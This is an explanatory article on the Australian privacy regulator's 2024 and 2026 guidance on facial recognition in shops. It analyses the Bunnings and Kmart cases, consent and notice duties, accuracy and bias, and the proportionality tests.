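# The Australian privacy regulator's guide to facial recognition in shops

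## What is the guide, and why did the regulator publish it?

*Facial recognition technology: a guide to assessing the privacy risks* is guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's federal privacy regulator. It covers shops and other commercial premises that scan the faces of people walking in to check for anyone the business already has on file. The OAIC published the first version on 19 November 2024 and a rewritten version on 29 July 2026.

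The first version was for private sector organisations considering such a system, according to DataGuidance's *Australia*, a summary from the time. The current version, the OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), is for "entities", a term that also includes government agencies. It covers only physical spaces such as shopfronts, and the regulator deals with age-checking systems elsewhere.

The guide is not itself legally binding. The technology vendor icetana AI is one of the few sources to state this outright, in its blog post *OAIC facial recognition guidance* (2026). A vendor's blog post is weak authority on its own, but the OAIC's own text fits it well. The OAIC tells businesses to read the guide together with the Privacy Act 1988, and the guide's footnotes trace the main obligations to the Act or to a tribunal decision. A shop can therefore breach the Act but not the guide. The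 guide shows businesses in advance how the regulator interprets the Act, though a tribunal can interpret it differently, as happened in 2026. The Act neither bans nor specifically permits facial recognition.

### The legal terms

The binding rules are the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) in the Privacy Act. Five matter here: APP 1 on governance and privacy policies, APP 3 on collecting information, APP 5 on telling people about it, APP 10 on accuracy and APP 11 on security.

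Under APP 3, a business may generally collect "sensitive information" only with the person's consent, which is a stricter rule than the one for ordinary personal information. Sensitive information includes biometric templates and biometric information meant for automated verification or identification. A template is a mathematical description of a face, fingerprint or gait that software can compare with others. The exceptions to the consent rule most relevant to shops are two of the "permitted general situations" in section 16A of the Act. One covers serious threats to life, health or safety, and the other covers suspected unlawful activity or serious misconduct.

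The guide is about identification, or one-to-many matching, which checks whether a face matches anyone in a database. Verification, by contrast, is one-to-one matching to confirm that a face belongs to a particular person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A shop looking for a few known offenders has to run identification on everyone who comes in, which causes most of the legal problems.

### From a consumer group's questions to an investigation

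For *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology in stores* (2022), the Australian consumer group CHOICE read the privacy policies of 25 leading retailers and asked them whether they used the technology. Three appeared to be using it: the discount chain Kmart, the hardware chain Bunnings and the appliance retailer The Good Guys. CHOICE staff who visited Kmart and Bunnings stores found small signs at the entrances that most shoppers would have missed. In the group's survey of 1,034 households, 76% of respondents did not know that retailers used facial recognition. Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar at Monash University, told CHOICE that Australia lacked "a clear set of regulations or guidelines" on appropriate use.

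CHOICE published its findings on 15 June 2022 and complained to the regulator nine days later. Its complaint, *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys' use of facial recognition technology* (2022), alleged breaches of APPs 1, 3 and 5 and relied on two determinations (formal decisions that close an investigation) from 2021. One concerned Clearview AI, a company that had gathered billions of face images from public sources. The other concerned the convenience chain 7-Eleven, which had captured customers' faces while surveying them about their visit (Steenkamp, Azzopardi and Banskota, *Using facial recognition technology*, 2024). The regulator had therefore already applied the Act to face scanning in a shop. But customer feedback is a weak reason for collecting someone's biometrics, and the new case would test a much stronger one, the safety of staff.

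The OAIC opened investigations into Bunnings and Kmart, both owned by the conglomerate Wesfarmers, on 12 July 2022 (OAIC, 2022). The Good Guys had already paused its facial recognition trial, and later that month Bunnings and Kmart told the media they would pause too. The Bunnings case led to the guide, while the Kmart case produced a separate determination in August 2025.

### How the Bunnings system worked

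The determination covers 6 November 2018 to 30 November 2021. Sources disagree on the number of stores, all of which were in Victoria and New South Wales. The OAIC's 2024 announcement and Bunnings give 63, while the OAIC's release about the revised guide and most law firms give 62. The pilot may explain the difference, as Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* describes a two-month pilot from November 2018, followed by a trial in at least 62 stores.

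Gadens, an Australian law firm, set out the process in December 2024. With some details from the later tribunal case, it went like this:

1. CCTV cameras filmed people entering and leaving, and the system split the footage into still images.
2. A server applied a Gabor filter, a standard image-processing technique, to each still to check whether it contained a face.
3. Where there was a face, the software measured points on it and produced a "vector set", which is a biometric template under another name.
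4. The store's server compared the vector set with those of the people on Bunnings' watchlist, which it held ready in its random access memory (RAM), the short-term memory a computer uses while it runs a program.
5. If there was a match, the system raised an alert, and a member of staff checked it by eye before anyone acted. If there was none, the system deleted the image and the vector set automatically, after about 4.17 milliseconds on average.

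Bunnings put people on the watchlist for actual or threatened violence, organised retail crime, serious theft, or behaviour that had led to a ban. It could list someone on suspicion alone. The list held 448 people at its peak, according to Abfalter's *Facial recognition and privacy*, a law-firm summary of the case. But the cameras captured everyone who came in, including children, and the OAIC put the total at "likely hundreds of thousands" of people.

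### Why four milliseconds count as collection

Bunnings argued that it had collected nothing from shoppers who were not on the list. The consent rule in APP 3 applies only to collecting sensitive information, so if Bunnings was right, it needed neither consent nor an exception for nearly everyone who walked past its cameras.

The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, rejected the argument in 2024. According to Sparke Helmore's *Facial recognition practices found to breach the Privacy Act*, she accepted that the process was "momentary" but held that the system could not work without taking in each person's image, and that the automatic deletion made no difference. Bunnings then took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace the Commissioner's determinations with its own decisions. Sparke Helmore's *Bunnings use of facial recognition appeal panel decision decided collection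 is authorised* describes the more elaborate version of the argument that Bunnings made there.

Bunnings said that the CCTV cameras and the recognition software were separate systems, so the recognition system had not gathered anyone's picture. The Tribunal found that the cameras were part of how the recognition system operated. Bunnings also described the vector sets and the matching as steps towards deciding whether to collect information. The Tribunal answered that creating information about a person is a way of collecting it.

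Under the Act, an entity collects information when it gathers it for inclusion in a record. Bunnings also argued that it had not collected unmatched faces, because it processed them in order to leave them out of a record. The Tribunal found that the images and vector sets had still been included in one, because they went into the system and stayed in RAM long enough for the matching to run, and the Act sets no minimum time for inclusion.

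Bunnings also argued that a plain facial image was not sensitive information, although it agreed that the vector sets were. It said that software had to process an image further before it became biometric. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* reports that the Tribunal followed an earlier decision about Clearview AI and found that the images were biometric information because Bunnings had collected them for biometric identification. On that reading, a shopper's image is sensitive as soon as the camera takes it.

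The Tribunal's answer on time seems right, and not only as a reading of the text. If duration mattered, a retailer could scan the same people in the same way and avoid the Act by buying a faster processor. Kind had given a more practical reason in a blog post on the day the first guide came out. However briefly the system keeps the data, a scan exposes a person to the risk of a false match, which could get them thrown out of a shop or contacted by police. Citing the Tribunal, the OAIC now states in the 2026 guide that there is no minimum period and that storage in RAM alone is enough.

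### The 2024 determination

Kind made her determination on 29 October 2024, and the OAIC published it on 19 November. The OAIC's one-page summary, *Bunnings determination*, lists breaches of four provisions.

| Provision | What it requires | What the Commissioner found |
|---|---|---|
| APP 3.3 | Consent to the collection of sensitive information, unless an exception applies | Bunnings had no consent, and no exception applied |
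| APP 5.1 | Reasonable steps to tell people about the collection | Bunnings did not adequately tell shoppers about the collection, its purposes or the consequences of not collecting |
| APP 1.2 | Reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that ensure compliance | Bunnings had not taken them |
| APP 1.3 | A clear and up-to-date privacy policy | The policies left out what kinds of information Bunnings collected and held, and how |

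The finding on APP 3.3 depended on whether Bunnings could reasonably believe that scanning everyone was necessary, and the Tribunal later disagreed with Kind on this question.

Kind ordered Bunnings not to repeat or continue the conduct. Within 30 days, the company also had to publish a statement on its website that described the determination and the breach and told customers how to complain. A year and a day after publishing the statement, it had to destroy any personal information it still held from the system. Kind noted that the company had cooperated throughout. Bunnings announced that it would seek review on the day the determination was published, and it applied to the Tribunal on 25 November.

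### The guide of 2024 and the guide of 2026

A determination deals with one company and its facts. Kind wrote that many people had been looking to the OAIC for clarity on how they could use new technologies lawfully, and that the OAIC was publishing the guide alongside the Bunnings decision "to that end". The guide gave other retailers the general considerations without their having to extract them from a long ruling. The drawback of the timing was that Bunnings was already preparing to challenge the reading of the Act published with the guide.

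The OAIC arranged the 2024 guide under four headings. Its factsheet from that month, the OAIC's *Facial recognition technology and privacy*, gives the gist of each, and Abfalter supplies the principles behind them:

- Necessity and proportionality (APP 3): a business may use the technology only where it is necessary and proportionate, and where less intrusive means could not reasonably achieve the purpose.
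- Consent and transparency (APPs 3 and 5): people need enough information, offered proactively, to give meaningful consent.
- Accuracy, bias and discrimination (APP 10): the biometric information has to be accurate, and the business has to address any risk of bias.
- Governance and ongoing assurance (APP 1): the business needs documented practices that it actually follows and regularly reviews.

On 4 February 2026 the Tribunal held that Bunnings could rely on exceptions to the consent rule after all, though it upheld the findings on notice, governance and privacy policies. Kind did not appeal, and the OAIC rewrote the guide to take in the decision. (The OAIC dates the decision to March in its release about the new version, but the decision itself carries the February date.)

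The 2026 guide has five parts, compared with four headings in the 2024 factsheet. Part A covers accountability under APP 1 and moves governance from last to first. Part B, "Lawful basis for collection", covers APP 3. It incorporates the factsheet's heading on necessity, separates consent from transparency, and sorts the possible justifications into "pathways": consent, a law or court order that authorises the collection, or a permitted general situation. It also includes a case study on Bunnings. Part C covers transparency and notification under APP 5, and Part D keeps the factsheet's heading on accuracy, bias and discrimination. Part E covers deletion and security under APP 11. The factsheet mentioned the duty to protect personal information but had no heading on it.

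## What does the guide expect on consent, notice and safeguards?

A shop needs the consent of everyone whose face it scans, unless a law or a permitted general situation excuses it. The OAIC concedes in the 2026 guide that valid consent is often impractical to get in places where the public can walk in. Consent is valid only if the person is adequately informed, agrees voluntarily, gives consent that is current and specific, and has the capacity to understand and communicate it. The guide lists these four elements with little explanation. The OAIC defines them in *Chapter B* of its general guidelines on the APPs.

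### A shopper walks past a sign

Suppose a hardware shop puts up a sign at the door about its facial recognition system, and a shopper walks past the sign and goes in.

Consent is informed only if the shopper understands how the shop will handle the information and what will happen if they refuse. Someone who never noticed the sign knows none of this, and CHOICE's store visits in 2022 suggest that most people miss a small one. A shopper who reads the sign learns that the shop scans faces, but a sign short enough to read on the way in leaves out a lot, such as how people end up on the watchlist.

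Consent is voluntary if the person has a genuine opportunity to withhold it, which depends partly on the alternatives and on how serious the consequences of refusing are. If a shop has cameras over every entrance, a shopper can refuse only by leaving. That is easy if there is a similar shop across the road, but much harder if the next one is an hour's drive away. The OAIC asks businesses whether they have an alternative process that does not disadvantage people who refuse, and a shop with cameras over every entrance does not have one.

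For consent to be current and specific, a business should generally ask for it when it collects the information, describe the purpose and ask for no more than it needs. A well-worded sign at the door could meet these requirements. However, consent does not last indefinitely, and people may withdraw it at any time through an easy process. Withdrawal is especially awkward for facial identification because the system has to scan a person's face to recognise that they have withdrawn.

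A business can ordinarily presume that an adult has the capacity to consent. For people under 18, it should judge capacity case by case or, where that is impractical, presume it from the age of 15. It must presume that younger children cannot consent. Cameras at a shop door scan everyone who enters, so the shop lacks valid consent for a ten-year-old, however good its sign is. The OAIC says limited English can also affect capacity.

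The OAIC concludes that signs alone "will not generally be sufficient" to show consent. It had already used those words in the 2024 guide, which Gadens quoted.

The Act recognises implied consent, which a business may reasonably infer from what a person does. But according to *Chapter B*, a business cannot infer it just from having given notice, or where the person's intention is ambiguous. Walking into a hardware shop past a sign is poor evidence of what someone thinks about the cameras, because people go in to buy hardware whether or not they have read the sign. In the guide, the OAIC advises against relying on implied consent for biometric information in general, because mishandling such information can harm or humiliate people.

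The OAIC treats an opt-out as a type of implied consent, since the business takes a failure to object as agreement. It accepts opt-outs only in limited circumstances. A business has a better case if it presented the option prominently, people probably read it, opting out took little effort and failing to opt out had no serious consequences. A shop could seldom show that its customers had read about the option. It would also have difficulty recognising people who had opted out, as it would with people who had withdrawn consent.

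### Where consent can work

The OAIC thinks consent is most likely to work where a business can contact each person before they arrive, and gives advance bookings and memberships as examples. A gym could explain its system when someone joins, ask for consent to it separately from the other terms, and give members who refuse a swipe card. If the gym instead put face scanning into the general membership terms, people would have to accept several uses of their information together, which *Chapter B* calls bundled consent. The OAIC warns that bundling can undermine the voluntary nature of consent. The gym would also need a way to handle couriers and guests, who pass the same cameras without having joined. Even with everyone's consent, the collection must still be reasonably necessary for what the business does.

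Law firms disagreed about how helpful the 2024 guide was on consent. Gadens complained that it had few practical examples of how a business could meet the four elements of consent. Steenkamp and colleagues, writing a week earlier, had credited it with tips on each of them. Biometric Update's *New facial recognition guidance for Australia addresses privacy in retail environments* partly supports Steenkamp and colleagues, as it describes separate advice on each element, including to assume that a person has capacity unless something such as language or disability casts doubt on it. However, such advice does not provide the worked examples Gadens wanted.

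The 2026 guide only partly addresses the complaint. Its examples of bookings and memberships show businesses what sort of premises consent might suit. But the OAIC still does not show what a valid request for consent would look like, and it now gives each element of consent a single line. This probably matters little for an ordinary shop, since the guide's practical message is that such a shop will need to rely on an exception.

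### Notice is a separate duty

A business that relies on an exception to consent must still take reasonable steps under APP 5 to notify everyone whose information it collects. With facial recognition, that includes every person the cameras capture, even those who match nobody on the watchlist and whose data the system deletes within milliseconds. The OAIC's *Privacy essentials checklist for considering facial recognition in physical settings*, a set of eight questions for businesses to use alongside the guide, also treats adding a person to the watchlist as a separate collection, so a shop has to consider what to tell that person as well.

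The OAIC's *Chapter 5* (2019) sets out what people should know. The list includes:

- who is collecting the information and how to contact them
- the fact and circumstances of the collection, and any law that requires or authorises it
- the purposes
- the main consequences for the person if the business does not collect the information
- who usually receives such information, including anyone overseas
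- where to find out about access, correction and complaints.

A full notice is too long to read while walking into a shop. The OAIC accepts that a business may put the main points on a sign and direct people to staff or a factsheet for the rest. At a minimum, the business must specifically and positively identify where it uses facial recognition and for what purpose. People should learn this before or at the time of the scan, or as soon as practicable afterwards, so the layout of the premises matters. Cost and inconvenience excuse a business from a step only if the burden is excessive in all the circumstances.

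### Why Bunnings' notices failed

Bunnings had two kinds of entrance sign. One mentioned only "video surveillance". The other, which the law firm Russell Kennedy describes as a later addition, read "Video surveillance, which may include facial recognition, is utilised." A privacy poster inside the stores did not mention facial recognition.

The Tribunal found that Bunnings' notices fell short, even though it allowed the company to scan people without consent. The National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026) quotes its objection to the word "may", which "did not positively convey" that Bunnings was collecting sensitive information through facial recognition. As Kind had found, Bunnings had also left out the purpose of collecting the information and the consequences of not collecting it. Bunnings could not rely on a general notice about cameras either. According to the law firm Holding Redlich,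 the Tribunal thought that people would not infer facial recognition from such a notice, especially while the technology was relatively new.

Bunnings argued that more detailed or prominent notices were impracticable in its stores. KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* notes difficulties including several entrances, customers arriving by car and differences in how well people read. The Tribunal still expected more. Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026), in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, report that the Tribunal considered the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of the information. A small shop might argue that it can reasonably do less, but it could still replace "may include" with "includes" in its notice.

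A hypothetical sign that dealt with the Tribunal's objections might read: "We scan the face of everyone who enters, to identify people we have banned for violence or theft. If you do not want this, please do not come in. Ask our staff for a factsheet." This would probably be sufficient notice, but shoppers would still not give valid consent by entering, because their only other choice is to go elsewhere.

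APP 1.3 also requires a privacy policy, which the OAIC says must refer specifically to facial recognition. Bunnings' policy mentioned images from video surveillance and other cameras in its stores, which the Tribunal considered insufficient. KWM reports that Bunnings thought it counterproductive to reveal facial recognition in the policy, because doing so could signal its tactics to offenders. The Tribunal answered that advance notice can itself deter offending, a point the OAIC now makes in the guide. Bunnings' worry had some basis, since someone who knows about the cameras can try to hide their face, but notice also protects staff if it keeps offenders away.

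### The risk assessment

The OAIC expects a business to carry out a privacy impact assessment before it uses facial recognition in any form. The assessment is a systematic study of how a project might affect people's privacy, with recommendations for managing, reducing or removing the effects. Government agencies must do one for any project with a high privacy risk. For businesses, the OAIC called it "best practice" in its 2024 factsheet. In the 2026 guide, the OAIC cites the Tribunal to support calling it a reasonable step under APP 1.2. That principle sets out the duty to have practices and systems that ensure compliance.

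Bunnings made no formal written assessment before or during its trial, and no written "threshold" assessment of whether it needed one. This was an agreed fact in the case, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Bunnings did take some steps on privacy, which the law firm Macpherson Kelley lists as legal advice, some staff training, limits on who could use the system and, later, a set of minimum standards. The Tribunal called these steps "random enquiries and actions" and found that Bunnings should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment from the outset. A business can therefore have a good reason to scan faces and still break the law by failing to assess the risks in writing.

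A chain can use one assessment for several stores if they are substantially similar, but it has to check for differences that call for more work. The OAIC mentions differences in the system's purpose, each store's record of threats, what the store sells, and physical features such as its size, the number of entrances and whether vehicles can drive in. The chain should record how it chose the group of stores and why it considers them similar enough. A retailer could not assess the store with the most violence and then apply the result to a quiet one just because they share a brand.

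The OAIC strongly recommends publishing the assessment, or a summary if commercial or security reasons prevent full publication. The business then has to act on the findings. Its written procedures should cover, among other things, who can use the system, how staff add people to the watchlist, review the entries and deal with false matches, and how people can see and correct information about themselves.

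A shop is still responsible if it hires an outside company to run the system. It should look into the vendor's past security incidents, ask for its data breach plan, and include privacy terms and a right to audit in the contract. It should keep reviewing the arrangement and, when the contract ends, ask the vendor to confirm that it has deleted the data. If the vendor is overseas, the shop may be liable for what the vendor does.

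### Accuracy and false alerts

APP 10 requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. For facial recognition, the OAIC sets no minimum accuracy, but it suggests that retailers trial the system, test it regularly afterwards, keep the watchlist up to date and have a person verify matches. It distinguishes false negatives, where the system misses someone on the watchlist, from false positives, where it matches two different people.

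A system with a low error rate can still produce many false alerts. In a hypothetical store, 10 of 10,000 visitors are on the watchlist. If the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | about 10 | about 9,980 | 9,990 |

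Staff receive about 19 alerts, and slightly more than half of them identify the wrong person. The system very rarely flags an innocent visitor, but so many innocent visitors come in that even a very low error rate produces this many false alerts. If only one person on the watchlist had come in, roughly ten out of eleven alerts would have been false.

The example also exposes a weakness in the guide. The OAIC tells businesses to check "the proportion of predictions the FRT system gets right" (FRT is facial recognition technology). Here that proportion is about 99.9%, but a system that never raised an alert would score equally well, because it would be wrong only about the 10 people on the watchlist. A more useful measure would be the share of alerts that are correct, which here is a little under half. The OAIC does ask businesses how they will manage false positives and false negatives, so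 a careful reader would probably work this out anyway.

An overall error rate can also hide bias. Suppose that 2,000 of the innocent visitors belong to a group whose faces the system handles badly, so that it wrongly flags 0.3% of them and only 0.05% of the others. There are still about 10 false alerts, but 6 of them involve this group, which makes up a fifth of the innocent visitors. The OAIC warns that even a highly accurate system may reflect bias in its training data, and it expects shops that use a vendor's system to make sure the system has been robustly tested for bias. The checklist also covers bias in the watchlist. If staff are quicker to suspect some groups than others when they add people, even a perfectly accurate system will reproduce that bias.

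The Tribunal accepted that the staff checks at Bunnings adequately reduced the risk of acting on a false match. In the example, the checker would have to reject about ten of the 19 alerts, all involving people who look enough like someone on the watchlist for the software to match them. The Tribunal did not think such checks made notice less important, and it counted even a low risk of a false match, with human review in place, as a reason to tell people about the system.

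### Deletion and security

Under APP 11, a business must protect the information it holds, and must destroy or de-identify it once it has no further valid use for it. The OAIC says a shop should generally delete the image and template immediately if a person's face doesn't match anyone on the watchlist. If there is a match, the shop should work out how long it needs the information and whether it needs the biometric data at all, since CCTV footage of an incident and a record of the match may be enough. APP 11 also covers the watchlist itself, including any copies a chain has sent to other stores.

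The OAIC also recommends, as best practice, processing faces on the device where possible, keeping the data in a separate store with its own encryption keys and access controls, and giving each kind of data an expiry time so that deletion is automatic.

### Automated decisions from 10 December 2026

A new disclosure duty for privacy policies starts on 10 December 2026. It applies where a business has arranged for a computer program to use personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The decision must also be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists what the policy must disclose: the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it contributes to. The July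 guide has only three paragraphs on the subject. The regulator released separate material on 30 September, announced in the OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* says the duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision, so a shop cannot assume that a human check exempts it. If an alert leads staff to remove a customer, it seems fairly clear that the program contributed to the decision. It is harder to say whether the effect on the customer is significant. The OAIC requires the effect to be more than trivial and tells businesses to consider whether they are limiting access to premises or to essential goods and services, and how their decisions affect children and other vulnerable people. A ban from the only supermarket in a town would seem to qualify, but a ban from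 one of several hardware shops is more doubtful.

Existing systems are not exempt. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty covers decisions made after it starts, even if the business collected the information earlier. That would include matches against an old watchlist.

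## When does the guide treat face scanning as necessary and proportionate?

Under the 2024 guide, facial recognition was not necessary and proportionate if less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The OAIC also told businesses to consider whether the benefits "clearly outweigh" the risks to privacy. Kind wrote that a business could not justify the technology merely because it was "available, convenient or desirable". In the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, she acknowledged that the technology may have been efficient and cost-effective for Bunnings, but she found against the company.

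Kind's blog post made the test look stricter than the Act requires. She wrote that a business that found the technology necessary and proportionate would also have to make sure people could give informed consent. Hardly anyone can give informed consent at an open shop door, so a retailer who read only the post might have concluded that shops could never use the technology. Kind had considered the exceptions to the consent rule in her determination but did not mention them in the post. The OAIC's 2026 guide sets them out as separate alternatives to consent.

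### Three lawful routes

A business that has people's consent must still show that collecting their biometric information is reasonably necessary. The OAIC tells businesses to consider whether they could achieve their purpose without biometrics, whether there is a clear public interest and whether people would expect a face scan there. If a gym offers swipe cards as an alternative, consent is more clearly voluntary, but it is harder to argue that scanning is necessary because the gym can control entry without it.

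A business does not need consent if an Australian law or a court or tribunal order requires or authorises the collection. Under the OAIC's narrow reading, the law must be explicit about the collection or authorise a practice that directly entails facial recognition. In South Australia, for example, venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines must use facial recognition to keep out people barred from gambling there, and other licensed venues may use it. A law that only told venues to keep barred people away from the machines would not be enough. The OAIC gives no example of a law that covers ordinary shops, so this exception is probably of little use to a hardware chain or a supermarket.

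Most shops are therefore left with the permitted general situations. Whichever route a business takes, the guide's flowchart (the OAIC's *Pathways for collection of sensitive information via facial recognition in retail spaces*) starts with the question of whether the information is reasonably necessary for one of the business's functions.

### Serious threats and unlawful activity

The two permitted general situations that matter most to shops have different conditions.

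| | Serious threat | Unlawful activity or serious misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exist | A serious threat to anyone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety | Reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct that relates to the business's functions or activities |
| Consent | Must be unreasonable or impracticable to obtain | No such condition |
| What the business must reasonably believe | That the collection is necessary to lessen or prevent the threat | That the collection is necessary for it to take appropriate action |

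A shop can rely on both at once, for instance when customers commit crimes by attacking its staff. To show that a threat is serious, it could point to physical violence, weapons such as knives or syringes, or behaviour that may cause serious psychological harm.

The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology* reports that the Tribunal saw "reason to suspect" unlawful activity as a relatively low bar. The requirement that scanning be "appropriate action" is harder to meet. According to the OAIC, scanning everyone is appropriate only if it is necessary to deal with very serious unlawful activity, such as repeated theft, violence and abuse. Even then, a shop should consider a more limited system, such as one that covers only part of the store.

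Both situations require a reasonable belief that face scanning is necessary. Someone in the business must actually hold that belief, and the facts must be enough to lead a reasonable person to the same view. In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, Kind (2025) accepted that the executive who sponsored Kmart's trial genuinely believed the system was necessary, but found that she did not have reasonable grounds.

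The parties in the Bunnings case also disagreed about what "necessary" means. Pinsent Masons says the Commissioner argued that it meant "essential". Bunnings relied on the OAIC's guidelines, which define it as more than helpful, desirable or convenient, but not essential or indispensable. The Tribunal agreed with Bunnings. The Commissioner had herself used the guidelines' definition in the Kmart determination, about two months before the Tribunal heard the Bunnings case.

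The OAIC uses three factors to assess whether a business's belief that face scanning is necessary is reasonable. The first is suitability, which covers how well the system deals with the problem and how accurately it matches faces. The business must also consider less intrusive alternatives and whether the benefits are proportionate to the effect on everyone's privacy.

### Bunnings: the same factors, the opposite result

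LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, an article in a magazine for lawyers, notes that the Tribunal kept Kind's framework but disagreed with her on the facts. Much of the disagreement was about what problem Bunnings was trying to solve. KWM reports that the Commissioner wanted the Tribunal to consider all retail crime in the stores, including crime by first-time offenders, whom the system could not recognise. The Tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower description of the problem as repeat offending by known offenders.

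The outcome of a case can depend on whether the system's effect is measured against all retail crime or only against repeat offending. Suppose a store has 100 incidents a year, known offenders cause 20 of them, and the cameras prevent 15 of those 20. The system has then prevented 15% of the store's retail crime but 75% of its repeat offending.

On suitability, Kind found in 2024 that the system was relevant to only a small portion of the threats Bunnings faced. In her post, she pointed out that a face mask or balaclava can defeat the technology. The Tribunal found that the system was effective against the people it was meant to catch. The OAIC explains in its case study that an alert let staff remove a known offender early, which led to fewer violent incidents than confronting the person after a theft or threat. The system could identify a fairly small share of all offenders, but the Tribunal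 gave weight to the serious incidents avoided and to staff feeling safer.

Bunnings (2024) said that its trial stores had clearly fewer incidents than stores without the system, and significantly less theft. It also said that the same group of people caused about 70% of incidents. That figure is plausible, and if it is right, many of these people must have been missing from the watchlist for Kind to be correct that the system was relevant to few of the threats. Bunnings' statement did not give the size of either reduction or explain how the company chose the trial stores, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the system.

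The Tribunal had more evidence to consider, including evidence from employees. KWM cites the large number of matches and alerts in support of Bunnings' belief. Those numbers are weaker evidence than they sound, because alerts show that the system flagged people but not that it prevented harm.

On alternatives, Klimt and colleagues report that Kind called facial recognition the "most intrusive option". The Tribunal relied on security experts, who had found no other control likely to identify repeat offenders effectively and consistently. It also relied on the stores' layout and stock. The stores were large, had several entrances and exits, and let customers drive vehicles inside, which made it harder for guards to watch everyone. Missing someone was more dangerous because anyone could pick up an axe, a screwdriver or a drill and use it as a weapon. Bunnings had said that with thousands of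 visitors a day it was "virtually impossible" to enforce its bans.

On proportionality, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reports a speech in which Kind argued that the system could address relatively few incidents, yet interfered with the privacy of everyone, including children. The Tribunal agreed that the intrusion was significant. However, Bunnings' records showed that staff in a store faced threatening or abusive behaviour at least every two to three days. The system's design also limited the harm to shoppers. It deleted unmatched faces within milliseconds, the risk of a cyber attack or of someone selling the data was low, and nobody could rebuild a face from a template. Fast deletion helped to make the collection proportionate, although it had not helped Bunnings to argue that it collected nothing.

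In its 2024 statement, Bunnings said the system was justifiable if it protected even one person from injury or trauma. The Tribunal's reasoning does not go nearly that far. If preventing one injury were enough, almost any shop could justify scanning its customers.

The Tribunal did not need to find that facial recognition was objectively necessary. According to KWM, the Tribunal acknowledged that views on this differed and asked only whether Bunnings could reasonably hold the view it did. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* argues that the regulator had appeared to treat "reasonable belief" as requiring proof. In the Kmart determination, however, Kind accepted that a business can reasonably believe a system is necessary without having proof that it works.

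### Kmart: refund fraud

Kmart scanned faces to try to stop people from claiming refunds for goods they had never bought. It started with one store in June 2020, added 27 more in the second half of 2021, and stopped in July 2022 after the OAIC began investigating.

In the system Kind describes, cameras took five or six images of each person at the entrance, and again if the person went to the returns counter. If someone asked for a refund in suspicious circumstances, such as without a receipt, staff could use the match between the two sets of images to find footage of that person entering the store. They presumably wanted to see whether the customer had brought the item in, but the OAIC has redacted this part of the determination, along with most of the figures. The system also checked people at the counter against a watchlist that the stores shared.

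Kmart had to store an image of everyone who came in so that it could find when a particular person had arrived. It therefore could not delete faces in milliseconds, as Bunnings did, and kept them for a period that the OAIC has also redacted. In SBS News' *Unlawful*, a Kmart spokesperson said the company retained images only if they matched a person of interest. That is accurate only if "retained" means kept beyond this initial period.

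Kind accepted that Kmart had reason to suspect refund fraud and that acting against it was appropriate. Kmart wanted to define the "appropriate action" to include checking customers against the watchlist. Kind called this circular, because a business that defines the action by its method will always need the data that method uses. She defined the action as detecting and preventing fraudulent refunds.

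Kind found the system only partially suitable for tackling refund fraud. It did not suit all five techniques that Kmart had described for refund fraud without proof of purchase, and Kmart's staff guides set out limits on its use even against those it did suit. The refunds it prevented were also small compared with Kmart's estimate of the fraud. Kmart blamed this on pandemic lockdowns and masks, and on stores that did not use the system fully. Kind took this into account, but she had no evidence of what more the system might have achieved.

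Kmart argued that an alternative should count only if it was obvious, practicable and equally effective. Kind rejected the requirement of equal effectiveness. Retailers usually combine several security measures, she reasoned, so it makes little sense to compare facial recognition with each of the others alone. She suggested that Kmart could have:

- put the returns counter at or before the entrance, so that customers could not pick up goods on the way to it
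- used radio-frequency tags to stop stolen goods leaving the store
- required proof of purchase and photo identification for most refunds
- employed more loss-prevention staff.

Moving the counter is the most convincing of these, because it removes the opportunity for the fraud without collecting any information. Asking for identification collects personal information only from people who want a refund, but it can provoke them. Kmart began requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns in August 2024, and its spokesperson told SBS News that threatening incidents related to refunds rose by 85% between then and March 2025. Kind acknowledged the problem but replied that refusing a refund can lead to a confrontation however staff detect the fraud, including by facial recognition.

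Kmart also had little written evidence that it had assessed the system. The Wesfarmers standards it had adopted required it to weigh the system against reasonable alternatives. Its compliance checklists recorded that the previous loss-prevention team "did not hand over any assessments", and Kind saw no evidence that anyone made one later.

On proportionality, the Privacy Commissioner weighed the small amount of fraud prevented against the scanning of tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, almost none of whom were suspected of anything. She also compared the amount with Kmart's revenue of $9.2 billion in the 2020 financial year. This comparison seems less useful, since it makes the same fraud look less important at a larger company. The comparison with total refund fraud is a better guide to whether the system justified its intrusion on privacy.

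The Tribunal is reviewing the determination, with hearings due in early 2027. The Bunnings decision will matter there because it is a guidance decision, which KWM says the Tribunal's non-judicial members must generally take into account in cases with similar facts and issues. Kmart can point out that the Tribunal did not count it against Bunnings that its system addressed only part of the crime in its stores. But the other differences between the two cases will be harder for Kmart to answer. Kmart's main problem was fraud rather than violence, it kept everyone's image for longer, and Kind found that its system had limited success even against the kinds of fraud it suited.

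### Does an alternative have to work as well as the cameras?

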